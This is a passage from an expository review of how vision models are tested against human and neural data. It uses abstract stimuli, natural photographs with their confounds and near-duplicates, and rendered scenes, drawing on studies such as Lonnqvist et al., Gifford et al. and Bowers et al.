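He compares the current position to that of someone who knows only polynomials and must describe a weight bouncing on a spring. The equation of motion shows that the movement repeats, even if nobody has yet named the sine function. Some artificial textures already work like this. Victor's laboratory generates textures that are as random as possible given a few local rules, and this known property has allowed researchers to relate people's thresholds to the statistics of natural images. But a known spectrum is far from a full description, because, as Victor points out, images that have the natural spectrum and are otherwise random look nothing like natural scenes.

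### Objects in fragments

Abstract tests have also found faults in networks that recognise ordinary photographs very well. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested whether networks can join separate pieces of an outline into an object, as people do when they see a pan in a broken line drawing. They extracted the outlines from pictures of 48 everyday objects in 12 categories and replaced them with dots or short line segments. The number of pieces varied across nine levels, from the maximum down to 12% of it.

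Fifty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose one of the 12 categories. Half saw dots and half saw segments. Everyone also saw the complete outlines and the colour pictures, which both people and most networks recognised easily. The team tested 1,038 networks, some of them directly, by mapping their usual labels onto the 12 categories. It also fitted a linear decoder to each network's features, using 120 new fragmented images for each condition.

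The curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results for people and 528 ready-made networks give roughly these accuracies, where guessing would score 8%:

| Share of pieces shown | People | Networks with a fitted decoder | Networks answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

The networks with decoders were as good as people when hardly any of the outline was left, but they improved much less than people did with each added piece. The exceptions were networks trained on about five billion images, which began to approach human accuracy, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which was close to it without a decoder.

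Segments show the direction of the outline at each point, which dots don't. People recognised more objects from segments than from dots. The networks did too on average, but by a smaller margin. Across the networks, training set size correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.59 with the advantage for segments. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn to link contours without special wiring if they have enough training data. This is plausible, but most of the evidence is correlational, and networks with more training data also tended to use more computation.

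### Brain responses to gratings, words and noise

The Natural Scenes Dataset contains brain scans of eight people who between them saw more than 70,000 photographs. Researchers have used it in hundreds of projects, usually testing their models on more photographs of the same kind. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned the same eight people again while they looked at 284 other images. These included 112 spiral gratings, 68 images of noise in different hues, 40 single words, and a few natural scenes for comparison, some upside down or redrawn as lines. Images that differ this much from those used to train or fit a model are called out-of-distribution stimuli.

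Gifford and colleagues fitted linear readouts from several networks to the responses to photographs, then used them to predict responses to new photographs and to the synthetic images. They divided each score by the noise ceiling. On photographs, AlexNet, a deep network from 2012, did better than a newer vision transformer in early visual areas and worse in higher ones, with differences of at most 10 percentage points. On the synthetic images, the transformer did better in both, by up to 25 points.

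They found a similar reversal with two networks of the same architecture, one trained to label photographs and the other trained without labels. On photographs, each network did better in some areas, by no more than 5 points. On synthetic images, the network trained without labels did better, by up to 10 points.

Because the images fall into known classes, researchers can also see which kinds of image a model fails on. The transformer's readout captured 40% of the explainable variance for altered natural scenes but only 13% for spiral gratings. Most of the images are visually simple and drive higher visual areas weakly, so Gifford and colleagues consider the dataset most reliable for testing models of early visual areas.

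### From natural film to moving dots

Models fitted to natural stimuli don't always do badly on abstract ones. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 66,000 neurons in eight mice during more than 900 minutes of natural video. They trained a single network core on these recordings, then froze it and fitted only the rest of the model to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video for each. They trained no part of the model on artificial patterns.

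The test stimuli included drifting Gabor patches (small gratings with blurred edges), flashing dots, moving noise and fields of drifting dots. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the model's predictions for Gabor patches reached a median noise-corrected correlation above 0.55. Models of the same design trained on only one mouse needed more than an hour of video to reach that level.

Wang and colleagues also ran a classical tuning experiment on about 30,000 neurons and their simulated counterparts. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for one orientation, the real and simulated preferences differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser criterion that included 43% of neurons, the difference was 7 degrees.

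This is a strong result, since the model had to predict responses to types of stimuli absent from its training data, but it only concerns the model's output. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025), in *Manifolds and Modules*, showed the same model drifting gratings and moving lines and dots, and examined its internal stages as physiologists would examine a brain. The early stage contained a group of units that responded strongly to everything, unlike any group in the mouse retina. The researchers traced this to how the network fills in the edges of its images. At a later stage, the model combined many specialised feature maps, each containing nearly identical units, whereas cells of one type in the mouse vary more. A model can therefore match the tuning of individual neurons while working quite differently inside. Since Wang and colleagues trained it only to predict the recorded neurons,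 there was little reason for its early stages to resemble a retina.

### Simple figures for vision-language models

Evaluators also use simple drawings to test vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. According to *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), the questions in BlindTest, a well-known set from 2024, include how many times two lines cross, which letter of a word is circled, and whether two circles overlap. The drawings have no context from which a model could guess the answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces examples in which leading models of 2024 got such questions wrong, but those models are now several generations old.

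Average scores on simple abstract stimuli can be misleading. In *NoReGeo* (2026), a test of basic geometry, average accuracy on simple properties of circles was between 35% and 48%, depending on how the question was presented. But the standard deviation between models was around 30 points, so the averages describe few of them. On one type of circle question, a version of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model family, scored 0% when given text and 99% when given the full image instead.

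A wrong count can come from missing a shape or from adding up badly. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) helps to tell these apart by asking GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 to list every circle, triangle, square, star and pentagon with its coordinates before giving the totals. An evaluator can then check the list against the image and the totals against the list. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) looks for the cause of errors inside the model. Vision-language models sometimes attach one shape's colour to another, and these errors are more common when the model's internal representations overlap more.

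### Do prediction scores test hypotheses?

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues for testing deep networks with controlled experiments. It criticizes the practice of ranking networks by how well they predict responses to large, varied sets of images. Such a score averages over every difference between the images, so it can't reveal which features made the predictions successful. The paper's main example is Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models. One Brain-Score dataset compares photographs with line drawings to measure the role of shape, but the ranking loses this comparison by averaging the conditions together.

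A model can also predict well using the wrong features. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dujmović and others added small patches of pixels to photographs, whose positions indicated the category of each image. A network trained on these images learned to use the patches. For some patch positions, its representational geometry matched recordings from the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, as closely as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The experimenters had chosen those positions to mirror the geometry in the monkey's brain, so the result shows that a high score can be misleading, but not that this happens often.

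The scores can also be unstable. One network ranked in the top 10 on one of Brain-Score's two V1 datasets and outside the top 110 on the other.

Bowers and colleagues want to put models through severe tests, an idea they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test of a claim is one that would probably show the claim to be false if it were false. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) describes one of their examples, in which people and networks learn to classify objects made of several parts. When the experimenter moves the top part underneath, people put the object in a different category but networks don't, even though they had classified the objects as well as people until then.

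More than twenty groups of researchers commented on the 2023 article. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues quote and answer many of them in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. Wichmann and colleagues argued that an explanation that predicts nothing can't be trusted. Summerfield and Thompson objected that psychological models are too narrow, since a model of crowding (the difficulty of recognising an object among close neighbours) typically can't explain how the brain fills in missing parts of the image. Spratling said that a model of vision should at least be able to process images.

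Bowers and colleagues reply that current networks explain neither crowding nor filling-in. They also reject the requirement that models be image-computable, because it excludes theories that explain real findings. One such model, JIM, recognises only line drawings but accounts for people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object are arranged. Bowers and colleagues say they do not want to abandon deep networks, and they accept that controlled experiments have sometimes favoured them, as when networks that learned without labels reproduced human illusions of gloss.

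Bowers and colleagues are right that an average score can't identify the cause of a success, but a benchmark can report more than an average. Gifford and colleagues score predictions and also separate them by type of image, so readers can rank models and see where each one fails. The 2023 article's claim that deep networks explain almost no psychological findings also looks less secure now that Lonnqvist and colleagues have found the human preference for line segments in many networks.

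Commenting on Mayo's article, Bowers sees only a little progress. Brain-Score has held a competition for tests that make models fail, but he reports that journals still prefer studies that find similarities. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted results better than older cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, but Bowers and others found that it could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. Bowers says a journal editor rejected this criticism, partly on the grounds that nobody should expect the model to behave like people in extreme situations.

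### Wrong mechanism or unfamiliar input

Remembering more than seven digits is not an extreme situation, but the editor's objection is stronger against some abstract tests. A network trained only on photographs might fail on a dotted outline because it can't link the dots, or because its training included nothing similar. In both cases it differs from people, who can make sense of images unlike any they have seen. But the remedy in the first case is to change the network's design, and in the second to broaden its training.

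One control is to compare two patterns that are equally unfamiliar to the model but differ in the factor of interest. A network that couldn't use the direction of contours would have done no better with segments than with dots. The networks did do better with segments, which means many of them had at least part of the mechanism. The masking test used the same control, because the fine patch was just as unfamiliar on a coarse background as on a fine one.

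Fitting a new decoder shows whether the features contain information that the model's usual output fails to use. With all the pieces present, the decoders of Lonnqvist and colleagues raised average accuracy from about 15% to 44%, so much of the original failure lay in the step from features to answers. The remaining gap to the human score of 83% suggests that the features themselves were also lacking, although training on more than 120 images might have narrowed it.

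The evaluator can also train the network on the abstract patterns, provided the final test uses different ones. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Funke and others trained a network to tell open contours from closed ones. It did well on contours like those in its training and very badly on other kinds. A network that had learned what makes a contour closed should have done well on both. In their own experiment, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small networks on fragmented objects, and the networks got better at recognising these but slightly worse at recognising colour pictures.

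If more natural training data improves a model's results on abstract patterns, the network's architecture probably did not cause the earlier poor results. The clearest example is the two kinds of mouse model, which had the same architecture and were not trained on Gabor patches. The kind whose core was trained on data from eight mice needed far less video from a new mouse to predict its responses to the patches.

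For brain data, it helps to measure how unfamiliar the stimuli are. Gifford and colleagues compared the brain's responses to each class of synthetic image with its responses to the photographs used for fitting. Predictions tended to be worse for more distant classes, but the correlation was only −0.36, so distance can't explain all of the variation in accuracy. They also left the most unusual photographs out of the fitting, and accuracy on these was between that for ordinary photographs and that for synthetic images.

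Some failures have simpler causes. A few of the words in the synthetic set appeared further from the centre of gaze than any of the photographs had, so a readout fitted to the photographs might predict these responses poorly regardless of the network's features. The network trained without labels had seen blurred and grey images in training, which may be why it did better on the synthetic ones. When Gifford and colleagues fitted and tested their models on photographs from separate scanning sessions, the scores fell by 6.5 points, so testing within the same sessions had exaggerated the advantage of photographs.

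The most direct evidence that a mechanism is faulty comes from changing the suspected part and repeating the test. This is easiest in a model whose parts have a known meaning, like the one Martinez-Garcia and colleagues repaired. They added the missing inhibition, saw that the error remained, and then found which strengths had to change.

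## Testing with photographs and film

An abstract test covers only the factors the evaluator thought to vary. A photograph of a street also contains shadows, glare, half-hidden cars and much else that nobody put there as a test, any of which could make a model fail. But natural images contain many regularities that a model can use to score well for the wrong reasons.

### What natural images add

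Some neurons hardly respond to anything simpler than photographs or film. Victor made this point about V4, and Gifford and colleagues found that their synthetic images drove higher visual areas only weakly. Related evidence comes from Li (2025), *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*. Li recorded 3,414 neurons in this midbrain structure, which receives signals directly from the eye, while mice watched four films. Li also flashed small spots to find the part of the view that each neuron responds to. The spots located it clearly for only about 67% of the neurons, and for 19% in one group.

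Li included only neurons that responded reliably, which may favour film in this comparison. Other artificial stimuli also did better than the spots. In earlier work, Li and a colleague had sorted collicular neurons into types using a wider set of artificial stimuli. The groups Li found from the film responses matched those types far better than chance.

Photographs also contain the nuisance variation that vision has to handle, such as the difference between a car seen from the side in sunshine and the same car seen from the front at dusk. Testing with them shows which individual images a model gets wrong. Two models might each name 80% of objects correctly, but one might fail on pictures that people find hard and the other on pictures that people find easy. Only a comparison picture by picture would show which model is more like people.

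### The case for more natural experiments

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that theories of the mind will not generalise unless researchers test them in more natural settings. They compare relying on simple experiments to studying the heart only in people who are lying down. The measurements would be very repeatable because rest removes most of what changes a heartbeat, but the heart evolved to cope with those changes.

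In several reported cases, a more natural setting changed the result. Researchers had dated an early brain response to about 100 milliseconds after the eyes settle on a new point, relying mostly on evidence from people who kept their eyes still while pictures appeared. In 2024 Amme and others recorded people looking around scenes freely, and found that the timing of the response depended on when the eye movement began, not when it ended. In another case, people who tried to memorise the objects in a 3D home recalled fewer of them than people who came across the same objects while searching for something.

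These cases support using natural tasks more strongly than they support using photographs. Even with natural images, staring at a fixed point while they flash up is not how people normally look at things, so replacing gratings with photographs would not have revealed the error about timing.

Carvalho and Lampinen want to keep using simple experiments. Like Peters and Kriegeskorte, they suggest gradually making tasks more natural, and they want the same model to predict behaviour throughout. An experimenter can widen the range of a factor already in the task, for instance by adding more kinds of object, or introduce a new factor that might matter.

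The standard objection to natural images, which Rust and Movshon made in 2005, is that the experimenter loses control. Carvalho and Lampinen agree that features of natural images are hard to separate. They add that difficult cases may be so rare in natural data that an average score hides a model's failures on them. They propose starting with natural images and changing them in controlled ways, even if the results look unnatural. In 2018 Geirhos and others used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Ordinary photographs could not show whether a network relied on shape or texture, because a cat's shape and its fur usually appear together. The altered pictures showed that networks of that time relied on texture more than people did, although the networks performed about as well as people on the ordinary photographs.

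Letting everything else vary also helps test whether a result generalizes. If an experimenter measures the effect of gaps in an outline on a plain grey background, the result may hold only for grey backgrounds. Repeating the measurement on hundreds of photographs gives an average effect and shows how much it depends on the background.

This is a good answer for any factor that someone has thought of and can manipulate. But controlling shape and texture doesn't separate other features that occur together in the same pictures, and Carvalho and Lampinen admit that it can be hard to know which ones matter.

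### Images compared with symbolic codes

Researchers who model memory and decision-making usually give their networks symbolic codes, which are lists of numbers that represent what is in a picture. They assume that the brain areas involved receive an abstract summary. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether using symbolic codes instead of realistic images affects how closely the models match people.

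One study used 5,760 pictures of 64 objects, eight from each of eight categories such as cars, faces and fruits. The pictures are computer renderings of the objects on natural backgrounds rather than photographs, and the objects vary in position, size and angle. People saw a sequence of pictures and judged whether two of them matched in category, identity or position on a three-by-three grid. In harder versions, they had to keep two comparisons in mind at once or use the result of one comparison to decide what to compare next. The researchers ran 12 such tasks with 20 people each, using pictures the models had not been trained on.

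Every model had a memory network, which received one picture at a time and output "match" or "no match". In one version, a vision network already trained on a large image collection turned each picture into features for the memory network. In the other, the memory network received a code of 85 numbers for each picture: 8 for the category, 64 for the individual object, 9 for position, 3 for rotation and 1 for size. In each of the first three groups, one number is 1 and the rest are 0. The team built both versions with five designs of memory network.

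Bai and colleagues measured agreement with people by correlating the model's probability of a correct answer on each trial with the fraction of people who were right. When they split the people into two groups, the groups' results correlated at 0.79, so people's errors depended strongly on the particular pictures. The code-fed models soon got nearly everything right, which left few errors to compare, so the team used copies saved earlier in training, when those models were about 80% accurate.

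On average, the correlation with people was 0.199 higher for image-fed models than for code-fed ones, with a 95% interval of 0.170 to 0.229. The image-fed version did better with all five designs and in all 18 kinds of comparison. The LSTM, a common type of memory network, scored 0.452 with images and 0.183 with codes. The interval reflects differences between the five designs, which all used the same vision network and pictures, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different network or different pictures. The best models reached only 64% of the agreement between groups of people.

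More accurate models did not always agree more closely with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, was more accurate than people on these tasks. But it and the other ready-made vision-language models generally matched people's pattern of answers less well than the models that took images as input and were trained on the tasks. Using a larger vision network didn't consistently improve the match either.

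Bai and colleagues also tested some simple explanations for the gap. Expanding the codes to as many dimensions as the image features lowered the code-fed LSTM's agreement with people to 0.115, and adding noise to imitate uncertain perception lowered it to zero. When they controlled for how alike the two pictures in a pair looked, the gap changed by at most 0.019.

The team's explanation is that the codes contain too little information about which pictures are hard. In the part of the code that identifies objects, a car is exactly as far from a similar car as from a pineapple, so nothing in the code leads the model to confuse the objects that people confuse. For position, the code gives the answer, while people have to judge it from the picture. On those trials, the code-fed models' agreement with people was almost exactly zero.

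Other codes may not have this problem. The face model that Guo and colleagues mention also works from a list of numbers, yet it performs about as well as neural networks. Its values are graded, so similar faces have similar codes. The input may not need to consist of pixels, as long as distances within it reflect how alike things look.

### Swapping frozen weights

The memory network might have learned something different from images, or the images themselves might account for the difference. To find out, Bai and colleagues trained an LSTM on codes, froze its internal weights and put it into a model that received images. They then retrained only the layers leading into and out of the LSTM. They also tried the reverse, and as a baseline they used frozen random weights. These were the correlations with people:

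| Weights of the memory network | Model receives images | Model receives codes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same kind of input | 0.452 | 0.082 |
| Trained on the other kind, then frozen | 0.446 | 0.138 |
| Random and frozen | 0.274 | 0.126 |

The first score is 0.082 rather than 0.183 because the code-fed models here had finished training. Weights trained on codes did practically as well as weights trained on images when the input was images, but no set of weights scored close to that when the input was codes. The internal activity of the swapped model also changed over time much as it did in ordinary image-fed models, though only in 8 of 11 versions of the analysis.

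So the input mattered far more than where the memory weights came from, although the memory network still needed full training. At the earlier stage, when accuracy was around 80%, frozen code-trained weights did better than random weights but worse than weights trained on images.

The experiment confounds the use of images with pretraining, because the vision network had already learned from a large collection of pictures and the codes had no equivalent. When Bai and colleagues replaced the vision network with a random frozen one, the models were right on only 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%, and the correlation with people fell to 0.025. Pixels are therefore not enough without useful features. But because these models can't do the task, their results are little help in working out how much of the 0.199 comes from images and how much from pretraining. Training the vision network from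 scratch on these tasks could separate the two. Bai and colleagues suggest testing codes that gradually change into the vision network's features.

### Two features that occur together

Realistic input can make a model's errors more like people's, but it doesn't make rival theories easier to tell apart. Suppose one theory holds that a brain area responds to distant scenes, and another that it responds to sky. An evaluator collects 100 photographs:

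| | Distant | Near |
|---|---|---|
| Sky visible | 45 | 5 |
| No sky | 5 | 45 |

Suppose that distance and sky correlate at 0.8 across the photographs, and that the area responds only to distance. Suppose also that the recordings are so noisy that even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only 0.5. On average, the distance model will score 0.5 and the sky model will score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, although the area doesn't respond to sky. With 100 photographs, the evaluator would fail to find a significant difference between the models about half the time.

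Testing on new photographs would not expose the error, because sky and distance are correlated in those too. The sky model would generalise well to any collection with the same correlation, and an evaluator could easily take this as evidence for the theory.

Variance partitioning is a better check. It compares what each model explains alone with what the two explain together. By squared correlation, distance explains 25% of the variance in the responses and sky explains 16%. A combined model also explains 25%, so sky adds nothing to distance. Both models explain the same 16 percentage points, and only distance explains the other 9.

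The most useful photographs are the ten that show sky without distance or distance without sky. If the evaluator instead chose 25 photographs for each combination of the two features, the correlation between sky and distance would be zero. The distance model's average score would still be 0.5, but the sky model's would fall to zero.

### Three theories of the same brain areas

Real theories involve many features, and the overlap can be harder to see. In *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015) studied three brain areas that respond more to places than to objects. Earlier researchers had proposed that these areas represent simple image patterns, distance or the kinds of things in a scene, and experiments supported each proposal.

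Lescroart and colleagues analysed brain scans taken while four people looked at 1,386 photographs. They turned each theory into a model. The first used nine numbers for the strength of fine and coarse detail at different orientations. The second used three people's judgements of how far away the main content of each photograph was, from under two feet to over 100. The third used 19 labels for what was in the picture, such as buildings, sky, fish or furniture. They fitted each model to the brain responses to 1,260 photographs and tested it on the other 126.

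All three models predicted the responses well. The category model did slightly better than the others overall, though in one area it was not reliably better than the distance model, and the models' ranking varied between people. Most of the explained variance was shared by all three models, and only the category model explained any that the other two did not. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good reason to prefer any of the theories.

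Much of this comes from the photographs themselves. Distant scenes often include sky, buildings and a thin horizon, which adds fine horizontal detail. The team also examined the images from two earlier studies that had favored distance or scene size as the explanation. In both sets, distance was correlated with the same kinds of image detail, so those results could not settle the question either.

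Most individual correlations were modest. The label "sky" correlated at 0.39 with one of the distance categories, and the average size of the correlations between features from different models was 0.11. To see how these could produce so much overlap, Lescroart and colleagues simulated brain responses to the same photographs. When they gave the features largely random weights, each model explained some variance that the others did not. When they used the weights estimated from the real brain areas, the models overlapped heavily, because the areas responded most to features that were correlated with each other. To tell whether a set of photographs will separate the theories, an evaluator therefore has to simulate responses with plausible weights as well as check the correlations between features.

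Fitting only one model to the same data can be misleading. In V1, photographs of fruit and vegetables produced stronger responses than average. Researchers do not think V1 recognises fruit, and the likely cause is that these photographs differed in contrast and detail. When the team compared the models, the one based on image detail predicted V1 best, and the category model explained nothing extra. This is reassuring, but the comparison worked because the candidates included the correct kind of model.

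Simple stimuli can help with this problem. Nasr and Tootell found that one of the place areas responds more to horizontal and vertical lines than to diagonal ones, even in plain shapes with no scene. Photographs could hardly have shown this so clearly. But we can't tell from the shapes how much such lines matter when a person looks at a real street. Lescroart and colleagues found no separate contribution from image detail in their photographs.

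They recommend building sets of natural images in which the features are less correlated but vary as widely as in everyday scenes. An evaluator could measure the features in a very large photo library and pick more of the rare combinations, such as distant scenes without sky. They advise against filtering out the troublesome feature, because nonlinear processing in the visual system can bring it back. The evaluator still needs a random sample to estimate everyday accuracy.

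### A simple model that scored too well

Models can also exploit regularities that no theory describes. In the mid-2000s, researchers tested object recognition on Caltech101, a set of 9,144 photographs in 102 categories. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so scores above 60% looked like progress.

Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, gave the same test to a model they expected to fail. It imitated only the first stage of visual cortex, using 96 filters that each respond to stripes of one orientation and width, with some adjustment for contrast. A standard classifier learned the categories from the outputs. The model had no mechanism for recognising an object that had moved, turned or changed size, but it scored 61% with 15 training photographs per category and 67% with 30. These scores matched or beat those of the leading systems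 they compared it with.

Either the simple model was surprisingly good or the test was bad. Pinto and colleagues checked by rendering cars and planes from 3D models, which let them control how much each object's position, size and angle varied. Telling two categories apart should have been much easier than the original test. But the simple model's accuracy fell quickly as the variation increased, and eventually reached the 50% expected from guessing. Giving it about 15 times as many training images hardly helped.

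The model had done well on Caltech101 because the photographs made recognition unusually easy. Backgrounds differed systematically between categories, so a classifier could use the background instead of the object. People had also framed the pictures, so the objects did not appear at random positions and sizes. Caltech256, a larger set with 257 categories, had similar faults, and the simple model was right 24% of the time on it.

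The systems in this comparison came before modern deep networks, but the check is still useful. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms* treats the simple model's score as a lower bound on the trivial regularity in a test set, and mentions that the model also did well on several standard collections of face photographs. An evaluator who compares models with people can also include a simple model. If the simple model's answers correlate with people's at 0.40 and a deep network's at 0.45, the network's score is weak evidence that it recognises objects as people do.

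### Photographers' choices

Professional photographs can contain cues that give away the answer. Many experiments on how fast people detect animals used pictures from the Corel Stock Photo Library. In *Animal Detection in Natural Images*, Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013) write that the library's animal pictures typically show a sharp animal in the centre against a blurred background. The pictures without animals were mostly landscapes that were sharp all over.

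Suppose 90% of the animal pictures have a blurred background, but only 20% of the others do. A program that answers "animal" whenever it detects blur will be right 85% of the time on an equal mix of the two. If people are right 95% of the time, the program will look like a reasonable model of them, though it can't recognise animals.

Zhu and colleagues used a collection designed to remove this cue. Its large photographs show a small animal in a wide natural setting, so researchers can crop one picture with the animal and one without it from the same scene. The difference in average brightness between animal and non-animal pictures fell from 21% of a standard deviation in the Corel pictures to 2% in the new ones. The difference in the mix of coarse and fine detail fell from 33% to less than 12%.

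People still detected animals very quickly in the new pictures, so their speed had not depended on the photographers' habits. But colour made a larger difference to brain responses than it had with the Corel pictures. The bias in the Corel pictures may therefore have led earlier studies to underestimate the role of colour.

To look for such cues, the evaluator can train a simple classifier on just the brightness, blur and spectrum of each picture. If the classifier predicts the correct answer well above chance, a model could be using those properties too. The evaluator can also cover the object and run the models again. Any remaining accuracy must come from the background or the cover itself, so the evaluator should cover the same area in pictures without the object.

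### Narrow collections

Even careful photographers can cover only some places and times. *Natural Images from the Birthplace of the Human Eye* introduces a collection from the Okavango Delta in Botswana, a savannah like the one in which the human eye may have evolved. The photographers took some sequences while following a troop of baboons, and others to vary one thing at a time, such as distance or the time of day. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* uses only 924 of these images, chosen because they were taken around midday in the dry season, with no man-made objects and with sky in less than a third of the picture. It also reports a comparison with a second collection of natural images, which is a sensible precaution.

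These choices suited the researchers' questions, but a model that does well on such images may still fail on a city street at night. A narrow collection can also contain accidental correlations. In the set Lescroart and colleagues used, 32 of the 62 photographs with fruit or vegetables were extreme close-ups, although people seldom hold fruit that close to their faces.

Film can be narrow in the same way, because a long recording may contain few kinds of scene. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, low-contrast scenes dominated the film and covered a wider range of brightness than the high-contrast ones. An uneven mix like this can inflate a score. If a model is right on 90% of low-contrast frames and 50% of high-contrast ones, and low-contrast frames make up nine-tenths of the film, it scores 86% overall. With equal numbers of each, it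 would score 70%.

The evaluator can find these gaps by plotting the number of images in each combination of brightness, contrast, distance and so on, and reporting the score for each combination. Matching natural images on one familiar statistic is not enough. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* reports that the object photographs in THINGS have the spectrum typical of natural images, but warns that the visual system may process objects differently from textures. A varied collection can also fail to separate models. In the recovery simulations with THINGS, even millions of random triplets did not reliably identify the right network.

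### Near-copies in the training set

A test on new images is fair only if the training set contains no near-copies of them. Photographers often take several pictures of the same thing within seconds, and websites carry cropped or resized copies of the same photograph. If one version is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can answer correctly by matching the test picture to the one it has learned.

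Near-copies of test pictures in the training set can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Suppose 20% of the test pictures have such a copy. Network A is right on 95% of these but only 60% of the others, so its overall score is 67%. Network B is right on 65% of both kinds. Network A appears to be better, but network B would do better on new photographs.

Film makes it especially easy to test a model on images that nearly match its training images. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 80% of a film's frames to training and the rest to testing. For any test frame, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the frames just before and after it is in the training set, and the two will usually be almost identical. The evaluator should instead assign whole scenes to either training or testing, or test on a different film.

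How to divide a collection also depends on what the test is for. Bai and colleagues split the views of every object between training and validation, because a model that receives an object's code can't learn what the code means unless the object appears in training. Their validation scores therefore measure how well the models handle new views of familiar objects, not new objects.

The evaluator can find near-copies by comparing each test image with all the training images, using both pixels and the features of a vision network, and checking the closest matches by eye. The evaluator can then remove the near-copies from the test set and score the models again. If one model's score drops much more than the others', that model probably relied on the copies. Near-copies are harder to find when a pretrained network's training images are not public. The safest test images are then unpublished photographs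 taken after the network finished training, provided they show different scenes from those already online.

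## Testing with rendered scenes and simulated environments

Rendering lets an evaluator set the many factors that determine how an image looks, such as distance, weather and lighting, instead of estimating them afterwards from a photograph. Ray tracing, a common rendering method, can produce images that look like photographs. The software follows a line from a virtual camera through each pixel, finds the first surface on that line, and calculates how much light the surface sends back to the camera.

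The experimenter can also change one setting and render the scene again. If they rotate a car by 30 degrees and keep the street and the sun the same, any change in a model's response must come from the rotation.

### Building a set of rendered objects

HvM, the set that Bai and colleagues used for their memory tasks, has 90 images for each of its 64 objects on average. It has three levels of variation, and the higher levels show the objects under more extreme viewing conditions. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, describe how they made a closely related set of 49 objects:

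1. Choose one of seven categories, then one of its seven 3D models.
2. Draw the object's size, position and angle at random. The largest size is four times the smallest, the position can be anywhere across the image, and the object can face any direction.
3. Lay the object over a randomly chosen photograph of a scene, and use each photograph only once.
4. Repeat until there are 40 images of every object.

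Because the draws are independent, the background gives no systematic clue to the object. Distance and sky, which correlated at 0.8 in the earlier example, would correlate at about zero in a large set made this way. Some objects still match their backgrounds by chance, and Cadieu and colleagues mention planes that were placed against a sky. They also list what their set leaves out, including changes in lighting and texture, and objects that partly hide each other. An evaluator who wants to vary the lighting can choose its direction at random too, but then has to render the background as well, or the shadows on the object won't match the scene.

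The ranges of variation in rendered images need to be wide. Cadieu and colleagues count a task as difficult only if simple models fail at it. On their images, models of the first two visual areas performed close to chance, while three deep networks did much better and ranked in a clear order. The simple models do well when the ranges are smaller, as Pinto and colleagues had also found.

HvM is especially useful because an evaluator can compare a model with both human answers and neural responses to the same images. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* describes recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, with each image repeated 25 to 50 times.

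The evaluator also has to decide what to keep out of training. Bai and colleagues held out only some views, so every object was familiar to the models. Testing on new objects requires holding out whole 3D models. A third option is to hold out combinations. For example, the training images might show cars lit from the left and right, but boats lit only from the left. If the model then fails on boats lit from the right, it has not learned to handle lighting separately from the object.

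### Scoring each kind of change

An overall score doesn't show which changes to an object cause errors. To measure this, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation*, tested 89 people and two deep networks on rendered cars, ships, motorcycles and animals. They changed the objects' size, position, rotation within the picture and rotation in depth, which brings another side of the object into view. Each change had four levels, from almost none up to 60% for size and position and 90 degrees for rotation.

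In some image sets, only one property varied. In others, every property but one varied, which shows how much easier the task becomes when that property is held constant. People saw each image for 25 milliseconds or less, followed by noise. For both people and networks, rotation in depth was the hardest change, followed by size, rotation within the picture and position.

This order depends partly on the range used for each change, because there is no common scale for comparing a 90-degree turn with a 60% change in size. The comparison between people and networks is safer, since both had the same images, but a random order of four changes would match the human order one time in 24. Kheradpisheh and colleagues suggest that people recognise objects mainly by matching flat templates. The result fits that idea but also many others, because turning an object hides some of its surfaces and so removes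 information any method would need.

### From flat shapes to a sunlit room

A renderer also lets the evaluator give a model the same task at several levels of realism. The first version might use flat shapes, the next might use solid objects under plain light, and the last might add textures, shadows and clutter. The rule for the correct answer stays the same, so a sudden drop in accuracy points to whatever the evaluator just added.

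*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ends of this range. It tested vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and learn how the patches relate. The networks trained on 6,400 images, each showing two flat shapes on a white background, to classify the shapes as the same or different. The images used 16 shapes and 16 colours, with random grain in the colours so that the networks could not solve the task by matching pixels.

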